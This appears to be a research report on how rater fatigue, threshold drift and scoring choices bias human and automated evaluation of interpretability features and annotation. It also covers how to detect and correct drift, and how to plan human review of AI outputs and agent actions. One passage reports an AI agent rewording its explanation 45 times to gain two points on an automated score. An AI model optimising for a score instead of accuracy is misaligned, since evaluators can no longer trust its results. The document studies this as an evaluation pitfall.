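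Labelling every image would cost too much. At 0.4 cents per rating, three ratings for each of 50,000 images come to $600 for a single explanation. Most of that money would go on images that neither activate the neuron nor show the concept. The method avoids this in four steps:

1. Choose informative images. SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a phrase, predicts which images show the concept. The researchers favour images for which both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate are far from average. One draw in five ignores these values and picks an image at random.
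2. Ask a narrow question. Each screen shows the explanation and 15 images, and the rater selects the images that show the concept. Three raters judge each image.
3. Combine the ratings, allowing for how often raters make mistakes.
4. Undo the selection when calculating the correlation. An image with ten times its random chance of selection gets a tenth of the weight.

The third step uses Bayes' rule. If every rater makes mistakes independently and at the same rate, η, then

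odds that the concept is present = prior odds × [(1 − η)/η]^(yes votes − no votes)

The researchers estimated η at 23% for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each net "yes" therefore multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3. If the concept has a 5% chance of being present before anyone votes, three "yes" votes raise that chance to 66%, but two "yes" votes and one "no" raise it only to 15%. A majority vote would count the concept as present in both cases. The starting probability can be the same for every image or come from SigLIP.

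Allowing for rater mistakes matters because most concepts are rare. If 1% of random images show a concept, a rater with a 23% error rate will select about 30 images that lack the concept for every one that shows it.

Choosing informative images cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and the Bayesian step cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about 3. Together they made evaluation about 40 times cheaper, so the researchers could test 1,000 explanations, with 180 images each, for $2,160 instead of about $90,000. A trial run with known labels suggested that the estimated correlations would still be off by 20% to 25% on average.

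The best explanation method averaged a correlation of only 0.21, compared with 0.15 for the runner-up. Part of this lead may come from SigLIP. On one of the two image models, the lead was 0.09 when SigLIP supplied the starting probabilities, but less than 0.01 when every image had the same starting probability. The best method also used SigLIP to learn its explanations, so SigLIP's mistakes could have favoured that method. But the method also did well in a test without raters, in which researchers used the explanations to find neurons that could recognise new kinds of image.

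The quality of the raters made a large difference to how well they agreed. *Beyond Top Activations* accepted only workers with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was only 0.40 in the trial run and between 0.19 and 0.27 in the main study. Three of the researchers labelled images for the same neurons as in the trial and reached 0.77. Some of the disagreement came from vague explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which no rater could have applied consistently.

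The error rate also depends on the concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), reported a rate of 13% after a trial with five neurons that had unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard". The later figure of 23% came from ten neurons. A team that uses either figure for its own raters could easily give their votes too much or too little weight.

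### How the question sets the direction of bias

Tired raters can make features look worse or better, depending on what they have to report. Suppose that two methods each produce features of which 60% are truly interpretable, and the rater's task is to report the interpretable ones. The reported share is then

0.60 × hit rate + 0.40 × false-alarm rate

At the start of the session, the rater has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. The reported share is 0.54 + 0.06, or 60%, which is correct only because the misses and false alarms cancel out. Later, the rates fall to 0.80 and 0.07, and the reported share falls to 0.48 + 0.028, or about 51%. The rater's discrimination (d′) is 2.32 at both times, and only the threshold, c, has changed, from −0.12 to 0.32. If the rater sees all of one method's features first, the other method will look nine points worse although it is just as good.

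The bias reverses if raters look for examples that do not fit, because each one they miss makes the explanation look better. If 4 of the 20 passages shown for a feature do not fit its explanation, the true fit is 80%. A rater with a hit rate of 0.90 and no false alarms flags 3.6 of them on average, for an apparent fit of 82%. If the hit rate falls to 0.70, the rater flags 2.8 on average, and the apparent fit rises to 86%.

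| Task | What a less attentive or more reluctant rater does | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Report interpretable features | Reports fewer | Features look worse |
| Flag passages that do not fit | Flags fewer | Explanations look better |
| Select images that show a concept | Selects fewer | Correlation usually falls |
| Pick the one passage in five that does not belong | Guesses more often | Score moves towards 20% |

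Showing the methods' features in a random mixed order prevents drift from favouring either method. It also preserves most of the difference between them. If the true shares of interpretable features are p₁ and p₂, the expected difference in reported shares is

(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × (p₁ − p₂)

With true shares of 70% and 50%, the rater above would report a difference of 15.0 points at the start of the session and 14.6 points later. A change in threshold can therefore substantially distort the share reported for each method while barely affecting the difference between methods. Lapses distort that difference more. If a rater answers "no" to 15% of features without paying attention to them, the reported difference shrinks by 15%.

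Showing features in random order protects a comparison from changes in raters' judgment only if all the features being compared are shuffled together. Raters for *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* generally saw features in random order without knowing which autoencoder they came from. But because of a software problem, they rated features from the autoencoders trained on attention layers separately. Any drift in their judgment between sessions would look like a difference between attention layers and the rest of the model.

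### Whether feature raters tire

None of these studies reports whether raters' verdicts changed the longer they worked. Any claim that fatigue biases feature ratings, including the drift described in the examples above, is therefore inferred from vigilance experiments and mammography.

Some of the workloads were long enough for fatigue to matter. Each rater for *Jumping Ahead* judged 81 features, which would take almost three hours at two minutes each. Each annotator for *C²R* made 450 predictions. The Mechanical Turk workers in Oikarinen's study took about 15 seconds per screen of 15 images, or one second per image. This pace is closer to a vigilance experiment's than to a mammogram reader's, although the images stayed in view. The full study required 36,000 such screens, or about 150 hours of work.

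The Bayesian step assumes that a rater's error rate stays constant. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a version in which the rate varied between images, and it performed slightly worse. Neither version lets the rate rise during a session. If raters make more errors near the end, the method will give their late votes too much weight.

In a long rating session, reviewers would probably have more lapses. Their threshold for calling a feature interpretable could rise or fall, because "Is this feature interpretable?" is a vague question. If features are shown in random order, teams could learn a lot with little effort by recording when reviewers give each verdict and comparing early verdicts with late ones.

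### Errors that a break cannot fix

Even an alert rater will overestimate how interpretable a feature is after seeing only its strongest examples. In Paulo and Belrose's task, people saw five passages, four of which activated a feature, and had to pick the one that did not. They were right 64% of the time overall, but 78% when the activating passages came from the top tenth of the feature's activations. This measured 14-point difference is larger than the hypothetical nine-point loss from drift.

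Tian and colleagues looked for relevant texts on which a feature stays inactive. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature of a small Google model, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A rater might conclude that one of these features detects all harmful requests when it detects only some.

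Most features did well in this test, but the researchers had first left out about four-fifths of their sample. They excluded features that had too few examples or that often failed to respond even to shortened versions of their own examples. The 6% may therefore not apply to features in general.

The result also depends on whether the generated passages resembled the feature's real examples, so Tian and colleagues asked annotators to judge 102 items without knowing their source. Of these, 62 were generated passages that had failed to activate the feature, and the annotators called 79% of them indistinguishable from the real examples. They said the same of 83% of the 24 real examples mixed in as a check. The other 16 items were passages written for unrelated features, and the annotators rated all of them weakly related or unrelated. Few rating studies include known-answer items like these,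 although they show how well raters are doing and can help correct for drift.

Which examples happen to come up can matter more than which autoencoder is under test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for automated scores. They varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that wrote the explanations, and the wording of those explanations. For each change, they calculated what share of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features:

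reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

A value near 1 means features keep their scores when the set-up changes, and a value near 0 means the scores are mostly noise. The table shows the results for detection, in which a language model uses the explanation to decide which passages activate the feature. Detection was the most stable of the four scores the researchers tested.

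| What changed | Reliability, small model | Reliability, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Text collection | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Model that wrote the explanations | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the explanations | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another draw about as much as expected by chance. Average scores were fairly steady, so a researcher who looked only at averages would miss this. Together, these four choices explained more of the variation than the design of the autoencoder did, for every score and both models. Some differences between text collections may be real, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but that can't explain the differences between random draws from the same collection.

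van der Ben and colleagues tested only one layer of each model, with at most 267 features per condition, so the exact shares are approximate. They also studied only automated scores. But human raters see a small draw of examples too, and their verdicts could be just as unstable. Showing a second group of raters a fresh draw for the same features would test this directly. More rest for the first group would not.

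### Automated scoring and its agreement with people

Automated scoring is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Besides detection, Paulo and colleagues describe fuzzing and simulation. In fuzzing, the scoring model decides whether the words marked in a passage are the ones the feature responds to. In simulation, which is older and more expensive, the model predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word.

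Scoring 100,000 features by detection with an open model costs about $590. Human evaluation of the same number would cost $216,000 at the rate in Oikarinen's study, $2.16 per explanation. That rate is for judging images, and having people read passages would probably cost more.

Some of the scores match human judgement more closely than others. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 4 how well explanations described 700 passages, covering 81 features. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Two scores that take less compute had correlations of 0.34 and 0.32.

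Fuzzing's lead over detection is hard to reconcile with the results of van der Ben and colleagues, who found fuzzing unreliable under every change they made. When they reworded the explanations for the small model, fuzzing's reliability was 0.24. A score that noisy shouldn't correlate above √0.24, or 0.49, with anything else. Fuzzing was therefore probably more reliable in Paulo's set-up, and a team can't assume that either result will hold for its own.

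Paulo and Belrose found closer agreement by giving people and models the same task, picking the odd passage out. Across 105 features, people's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with that of Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. Claude's scores seem to match people's nearly as well as people's scores match each other, although each person saw only three to five sets of passages per feature in that comparison. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, picked the right passage only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing.

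The human raters in this study were the researchers themselves. They shuffled the features because people carry information from one item to the next. Automated scoring has the advantage that the model starts afresh each time, so its earlier verdicts don't affect later ones.

Agreement on single verdicts can also hide disagreement about features. In *C²R*, GPT-5-mini and the annotators almost always made the same prediction, but the correlation between their feature scores was only 0.74. A few disagreements can change a feature's score considerably, so a team that wants to rank features should report the correlation as well.

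### When expert explanations score worse

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of explanations for the same 27 features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Delphi, the software that grew out of Paulo and colleagues' work, produced the first set. An AI agent that could run its own tests on each feature produced the second. Interpretability experts wrote the third after trying their own prompts and turning features up or down to see how the model's output changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, scored all the explanations.

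| Explanations by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The study's summary gives 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the experts' figure is their detection score alone, while the other two figures are averages of three scores. When the experts' scores are also averaged, they trail Delphi by 16 points rather than 26. The gap almost disappears on the embedding score, which measures how similar an explanation is in meaning to the passages.

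The experts still did much worse on detection and fuzzing, and individual features suggest why. For one feature, Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts wrote that the feature also responded to "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activated it, but their explanation scored 59%. If the rarer phrases hardly ever appear in the test passages, covering them barely improves the score, while the extra detail gives the scoring model more chances to make mistakes.

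The experts said that another feature predicted a next word related to applications. Their explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are easier to explain by their effect on the model's output. Detection tests only whether an explanation predicts activation, so a correct account of a feature's effect on the output can score badly.

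A high detection score means that a particular model could use the explanation to sort a particular set of passages. An explanation can pass this test and still be incomplete or unhelpful to a person. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged that 19 of 50 Delphi explanations failed at least one of their criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature was mainly about output, three were unclear, and two were factually wrong.

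The experts wrote their explanations to meet the researchers' criteria for a good one, which does not show that the explanations were better or that the scores were mistaken. Some of the explanations may really have been poor predictors of activation. One scored about 30% on detection, well below the 50% expected from guessing, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. A fairer comparison would have people sort the same passages using each explanation. If people did well with the experts' versions, the problem would lie with the scoring model, and a stronger model might do better.

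Optimising for the score makes these problems worse. The AI agent could test its hypotheses about a feature, but in one run it spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation to gain two percentage points. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its explanations came to resemble Delphi's. A tired rater makes different mistakes at different times, so several raters' mistakes may partly cancel out, but a scoring model that scores short phrases higher will do so for every feature, however many times it is run.

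### Dividing the work between people and models

The best way to divide the rating between people and automated scoring depends partly on the budget. In the trial run for *Beyond Top Activations*, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per explanation, or as 100 human ratings combined with SigLIP's estimates. The researchers recommend automated scoring for budgets under 100 ratings, a combination for 100 to 1,000, and people alone above that. These figures apply to recognisable objects in photographs, where SigLIP is strong. The thresholds could be very different for language model features.

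For language models, it makes sense to score all features automatically and have people check a random sample, including features with low scores. If people see only high-scoring features, they can find bad explanations that received high scores but not good ones that received low scores. Each rater should see strong and weak examples, passages that resemble them but do not activate the feature, and a few items with known answers, with all methods mixed together. At least two people should judge some of the same features, each using a different sample of examples. With only 15 passages per feature, a rater who is right 64% of the time has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so a small sample is more informative about a method's average than about any one feature. People may also fail to recognise what some features respond to, however many examples they see.

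## Finding and correcting drift in annotation records

A team can't tell from finished labels alone whether its reviewers drifted. A long run of "no" verdicts near the end could come from a tired reviewer or from a stretch of items with nothing to find. To tell these apart, the team has to collect extra information during labelling.

### Collecting the right records

1. Give each reviewer the items in a different random order. When everyone works through the same list, hard items that happen to come late look like fatigue. Random orders spread them out, so any clear trend that remains probably comes from the reviewers. It could still be fatigue, practice or a change in what they expect to find.
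2. Log the time of every verdict. The log shows when reviewers stopped work, which helps to separate fatigue from practice. Fatigue should ease after a break, while skill gained through practice should last. The log can't show whether a reviewer spent a gap resting or doing other work.
3. Show some early items again late in the run, without marking them as repeats. If the verdict changes, the item's difficulty can't be the reason. Nobody needs to know the correct answer, but without it the team can't tell whether the reviewer got better or worse. Reviewers who remember an item may also simply repeat their old verdict.
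4. Mix in known-answer items, both targets and non-targets. These give a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each part of the run, so they do show whether the reviewer got worse, though not why.
5. Model the verdicts by position, with separate terms for targets and non-targets and for each reviewer.

Known-answer items are common in paid online labelling, where people call them gold questions, but they are difficult to write. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) describes research on making them hard enough that workers don't spot them, yet easy enough that a wrong answer suggests low effort. When the pool is small, workers see the same questions again and flag them, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends using enough gold questions, with enough variety,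 to represent the real data.

The model in the fifth step can use the same two quantities as before, discrimination and threshold. Let t be +½ for a target and −½ for a non-target, and let s be the number of items since the last break. Then for each reviewer

z(probability of reporting) = (d′ + b·s)·t − (c + a·s)

At s = 0 this gives the usual hit and false-alarm rates. Here a is the change in threshold per item, and b is the change in discrimination. A model of overall accuracy would combine the two changes. A model that pooled all reviewers could show no drift if some became stricter while others became looser.

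Adding the number of items reviewed since the start of the project to the model helps separate practice from time on task, and adding the share of targets among recent items helps detect changed expectations. But fatigue and boredom both build up during a session and ease after a break, so the model can't separate them. Lapses will also look like a loss of discrimination unless the known-answer items include some very obvious targets. If reviewers choose when to stop, the late positions are a biased sample, as in the English mammography data.

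### A small example with repeated items

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two of the researchers read 1,000 sentences from language-technology papers and marked each use of the phrase "rather than" as annoying or legitimate. They worked in shuffled order, in two batches on different days, without knowing whether a sentence dated from 2019 or 2026. Later they relabelled 80 early items without seeing their first labels.

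The first annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80, and the second to 67. Changes alone show only inconsistency, whereas drift would make more labels change in one direction than the other. The first annotator's labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, and the second annotator's changed to it twice and never away. McNemar's test, which measures how surprising such a split would be if both directions were equally likely, detected no drift in either annotator.

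The test had almost no chance of finding any drift. With seven changes, the result would be significant at the usual 5% level only if all seven went in the same direction, and with two changes it could not be significant at all. 80 repeats are too few to detect drift in a label that few items get.

The second annotator marked 5.6% of the 2026 sentences as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, but the rate was flat within each batch. Fatigue that builds up during a session would produce a trend within batches, so a difference between the two labeling days is a likelier cause. Fitting a single trend line to all the verdicts would have made the jump look like gradual drift.

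Changed expectations don't easily explain it either. Annotators might widen the category of annoying uses when such uses are rare, as participants did with blue dots in Levari's experiments. But the second batch had a larger share of 2026 sentences, where annoying uses were more common, so this account predicts a lower rate there. The first annotator felt that the phrase had become more annoying with repetition, but their labels show no net rise, so reviewers' reports of their own drift evidently can't replace measuring it.

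### The Setswana sentiment study

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger change. Three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They trained on 65 of the tweets, discussing their disagreements between rounds, then labelled the rest in their own time in seven batches of 500.

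The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that corrects for chance by assuming that all k labels are equally likely:

κ = (share of pairs that agree − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two annotators gave a tweet the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). Agreement for the whole dataset was 0.76, which is "excellent" by convention but does not show the decline. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore want researchers to report agreement batch by batch.

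Harder tweets could have caused some of the fall. Everyone labelled the batches in the same order, so the effect of a batch's content can't be separated from the effect of its place in the campaign. Agreement was nearly the same for short and long tweets, and for tweets that a language detector rated as clearly Setswana and only possibly Setswana. But annotators found it hardest to tell a neutral statement from a negative judgement, often in indirect or ironic political comment, and neither tweet length nor the detector's rating captures that difficulty.

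Annotators also began to give the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot. However, runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If an annotator labels randomly ordered tweets independently and uses each label with probability pᵢ, then

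average run length ≈ 1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

The final labels were about 15% positive, 41% negative and 42% neutral, so runs of the same label would average 1.56 labels even with no autopilot. In a batch with 70% neutral tweets, 15% positive and 15% negative, the average would be 2.15, which is above the 1.8 at which the researchers suggest an alert. A better warning would compare each annotator's runs with those in a random shuffle of the same labels.

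Labeling speed had no visible link to agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but most of the drop happened between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Annotators took about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they didn't. Practice could explain the early speedup. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), annotators also got faster over roughly their first 25 tweets.

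A steady pace is therefore weak evidence that annotators are still working carefully. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed annotators on each of 60 pairs of stories and treated their consistent pace as a sign that they were not rushing. That is a reasonable check for rushing, but the largest fall in agreement among the Setswana annotators came after their pace had levelled off. The lack of a link for single tweets doesn't rule out lapses either, because people answer quickly both when a tweet is easy and when they haven't read it properly.

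### Why labels given within a minute agreed

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and the last annotator's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that annotators who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and similar ideas about borderline cases, and that no intervening session has shifted their standards. But energy and standards should change gradually, whereas agreement dropped sharply once the labels were more than a minute apart and was no lower for gaps of up to a day. That last comparison is rough because the second row has only 120 tweets.

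Contact between the annotators would fit a sharp drop better. At 9 to 20 seconds per tweet, all three had to stay within about three to seven tweets of one another to finish the same one within a minute. People who start together but work separately soon drift further apart than that. If one takes 15 seconds per tweet and another is 10% faster, they are a minute apart after 40 tweets. The students finished 901 tweets this closely together, which suggests that they were deliberately keeping pace with one another, perhaps in the same room. The software hid their labels from one another but couldn't stop them from talking, though there is no direct evidence that they did. If they talked, the 0.98 measures how well they could reach a consensus and is weak evidence of what each would have decided alone.

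Batch order complicates both explanations. The three labels were less than a day apart on average in the first two batches, and more than 20 days apart in the seventh. The 901 tweets labelled within a minute would nearly fill two batches. Anything that lowered agreement in later batches, such as fatigue or harder tweets, would therefore make long gaps look harmful.

The academic calendar could have had the same effect. The first three batches fell in ordinary teaching weeks in March. The fifth, where agreement dropped most, coincided with tests and deadlines at the end of a term, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Abdulmumin and colleagues think this pressure led the students to spread out their work, which lowered agreement. But busy students may also label less carefully, whether or not they work at the same time as others.

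Comparing labels made close together in time with labels made further apart, within the same batch, would remove most of the effect of batch order and calendar date. The researchers have released the timestamps needed to do this. An experiment could go further by randomly assigning tweets to be labelled at the same time or days apart, with the annotators in separate rooms. Until someone runs one, the recommendation to finish each batch within 48 hours is sensible and takes little effort. Their other suggestion, live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets together, is riskier because it could raise agreement by making the labels less independent.

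### High agreement with more misses

Tired reviewers can miss the same things, and their agreement can rise even as they miss more. Suppose two reviewers each have a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, make their errors independently, and inspect items of which 10% are targets. They give the same verdict on 82% of items. If both become stricter, so that their hit rates fall to 0.75 and their false-alarm rates to 0.03, their discrimination (d′) stays the same and they agree on 91% of items, but each now misses 25% of targets instead of 10%. Agreement can also fall when reviewers improve, for example if one of three learns to recognise irony before the others do.

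The same caution applies to the largest study that found no decline. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) examined about nine million annotations that Amazon Mechanical Turk workers produced over several months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, accuracy went from 97.9% at the start to 96.6% at the end for image descriptions, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other people's questions and answers about images.

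Accuracy here meant agreement with a majority of workers. To test that standard, Hata and colleagues judged 1,000 items themselves and matched the majority 98.2% of the time. They also had new workers vote again on 15,000 items six months later, and those votes matched 99.3% of the time. It is therefore unlikely that the workers drifted together far enough to make the majority unreliable.

The study could still have missed fatigue within a session. The researchers measured time as a percentage of each worker's whole period on the task, often spread over weeks, so the start and end of that period both include work done while fresh and work done while tired. They also reported overall accuracy, which can stay level while misses rise and false alarms fall. Workers could leave at any time, and in a follow-up experiment those whose work fell below the required standard tended to drop out. The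 study is good evidence that months of repetitive labelling need not wear people down, but it shows little about how they perform in the second hour of a session.

Hata and colleagues found that a worker's first five tasks predicted accuracy in the last tenth of their work to within 3.4 percentage points on average. They suggest that teams can use fewer known-answer items once they have identified good workers. That makes sense for deciding whom to keep, but detecting drift requires known-answer items throughout the work.

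### Order effects and short breaks

An item can also affect the verdicts on the items that follow it. Zamaraeva and colleagues checked whether an especially blatant use of the phrase made their two annotators more likely to mark the next five items as annoying. They found no increase, though there were only six blatant cases. One annotator marked 9% of the items that followed as annoying, against 11% otherwise, and the other marked 5% against 9%. Random order keeps such carry-over from favouring one group of items but doesn't prevent it.

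Many annotation teams schedule breaks, usually based on what annotators report. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), annotators labelled 3,000 Bangla memes in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes and a limit of about 40 to 50 memes a day. The team set the daily limit after annotators in a trial said that beyond it they became less attentive and found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. The team published no comparison with other schedules.

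*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) reports one of the few experiments on breaks in labelling. Mechanical Turk workers each did one of three tasks: rating Wikipedia articles, matching database entries or identifying the subjects of images. Some got short breaks with a comic to read or a small gambling game, and others got none. Each of the nine groups had 30 workers. Comics kept people working longer on the first two tasks, and the game did so only for the Wikipedia ratings. On the image task, which consisted of quick yes-or-no judgements, the game drove people away. Accuracy on known-answer items did not change significantly.

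That fits the wider evidence. *Give me a break!*, a 2022 meta-analysis of very short breaks, found that they made people feel more energetic and less tired, by about 0.35 standard deviations each. Performance improved by an average of 0.16 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.37. Short breaks are worth having for the reviewers' sake, but a team shouldn't assume the breaks have removed the drift.

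*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025), a thesis on choosing annotators by mood and tiredness, uses simulated annotators and assumes that fatigue lowers their performance by 2% or 4%. The results show what a scheduling system might gain if fatigue has that effect on real people, but a simulation can't establish whether it does.

### How many known targets a comparison needs

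Suppose a team wants to know whether the hit rate falls from 0.90 early in the session to 0.80 late in it. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If h₁ and h₂ are the two hit rates and m is their average, the number of targets needed in each period is

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂))]² / (h₁ − h₂)²

With these rates, n = (0.99 + 0.42)² / 0.01, or about 200 targets per period. At 1% prevalence, a sample with 200 targets contains about 20,000 items, so the team would need 40,000 items for the two periods and would have to know which were targets. If it wants a separate answer for each reviewer, each one has to inspect 40,000 items.

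Using the same targets in both periods can reduce the number needed. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* explains that these paired data need a test for dependent proportions, such as McNemar's. If 12% of the targets go from hit to miss and 2% from miss to hit, about 110 targets are enough to detect the change. Reusing targets doesn't reduce the number if a reviewer's verdicts on the same target are unrelated between periods. Reviewers may also remember targets, which can hide the drift.

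Planting targets is an alternative to inspecting 20,000 items, but it may raise the hit rate being measured, because people find a larger share of targets when there are more of them. Probe trials work as a remedy for the same reason. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites a rule of thumb from research on estimation tasks that sets the number of known-answer items at the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For 10,000 labels that is 100 items, which would be too few to detect this fall even if all of them were targets.

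False alarms are much easier to track than misses. Detecting a fall in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 5% takes about 435 non-targets per period, which arrive within the first 440 items at 1% prevalence. A stricter threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so a falling false-alarm rate is an early warning that reviewers may also be missing more targets. However, a reviewer who gets worse at telling targets from non-targets can miss more targets without raising fewer false alarms, so this check won't reveal every problem.

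### Correcting a drifted share

If a team knows its reviewers' error rates, it can estimate the true share of targets, p, from the share they reported. The reported share follows the same formula as in the earlier feature-rating example, with p in place of 0.60:

observed share = p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

Collecting the terms with p gives

observed share − false-alarm rate = p × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

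p = (observed share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

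In the feature-rating example, drift lowered the reported share from 60% to about 51%. With the rater's late hit rate (0.80) and late false-alarm rate (0.07), the correction gives (0.508 − 0.07) / (0.80 − 0.07) = 0.438 / 0.73 = 0.60, the true share. The correction applies only to the total and can't be used to identify which verdicts were wrong.

### When the correction fails

The error rates have to come from the same part of the session as the verdicts. If the team uses the rates from the start of the session, 0.90 and 0.15, the corrected figure is (0.508 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 48%, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 51%.

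Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines the same mistake in comparisons between language models, where researchers measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every model. The resulting bias grows as the hit rate gets closer to the false-alarm rate, because the correction divides by the difference between them. In a test with biology questions, one such comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs, some of a kind that the 164 didn't include. The paper describes this transfer as plausible but untested.

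Small sets of known-answer items make the result very uncertain. With m known targets, r known non-targets and n real items, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + p²h(1 − h)/m + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/r] / (h − f)²

where q is the observed share, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. Suppose the late verdicts in the example cover 1,000 features. With 20 known-answer items of each kind, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points, which is larger than the nine-point drift the team wants to correct. With 200 of each kind, it is between six and seven points.

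In a real case from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3% of 225 pregnant women tested positive on a rapid HIV test, and the correction lowered the estimated HIV prevalence to 2.4%. The corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the false-alarm rate was estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

Even with good data, the correction is unreliable when targets are rare. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 reports 10.7% of items. If the team estimates the false-alarm rate at 0.09, the corrected prevalence will be 2.4%, and if it estimates 0.11, the corrected prevalence will be below zero. When a reviewer reports nothing, as an automated judge did in *Catching One in Five* (2026), no correction can recover the number of targets missed.

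Known-answer items that are easier than the real ones cause an error that more data won't fix. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) warns that people can pass attention checks that stand out and still do badly on the actual task. If the tired rater in the example has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02 on easy known-answer items, the correction gives (0.508 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 52%, and removes almost none of the drift. The safest known-answer items are drawn at random from the real work and have verdicts that several rested experts reached independently. At low prevalence, though, a random draw will contain very few targets.

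## Planning human review of AI outputs and agent actions

The evidence from laboratories, screening programmes and labelling projects applies better to some reviewers of AI systems than to others, because they do at least three different jobs. Some rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train the model. Some check finished work, such as a pull request (a proposed change to a program's code). Others approve or refuse an agent's actions while it runs.

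| Job | Who sets the pace | How common targets are | Whether the reviewer learns the outcome | Closest earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs for training | The rater, often under a quota | Varies with the model and the question | Almost never | Annotation records, prevalence experiments without feedback |
| Checking finished work | The reviewer, with a queue building up | Serious faults are uncommon | Sometimes, if a fault surfaces later | Mammography |
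| Approving actions | The agent, which stops and waits | Harmful actions are probably very rare | Soon after a wrong refusal, often never after a wrong approval | Vigilance experiments, interrupted mammogram reading |

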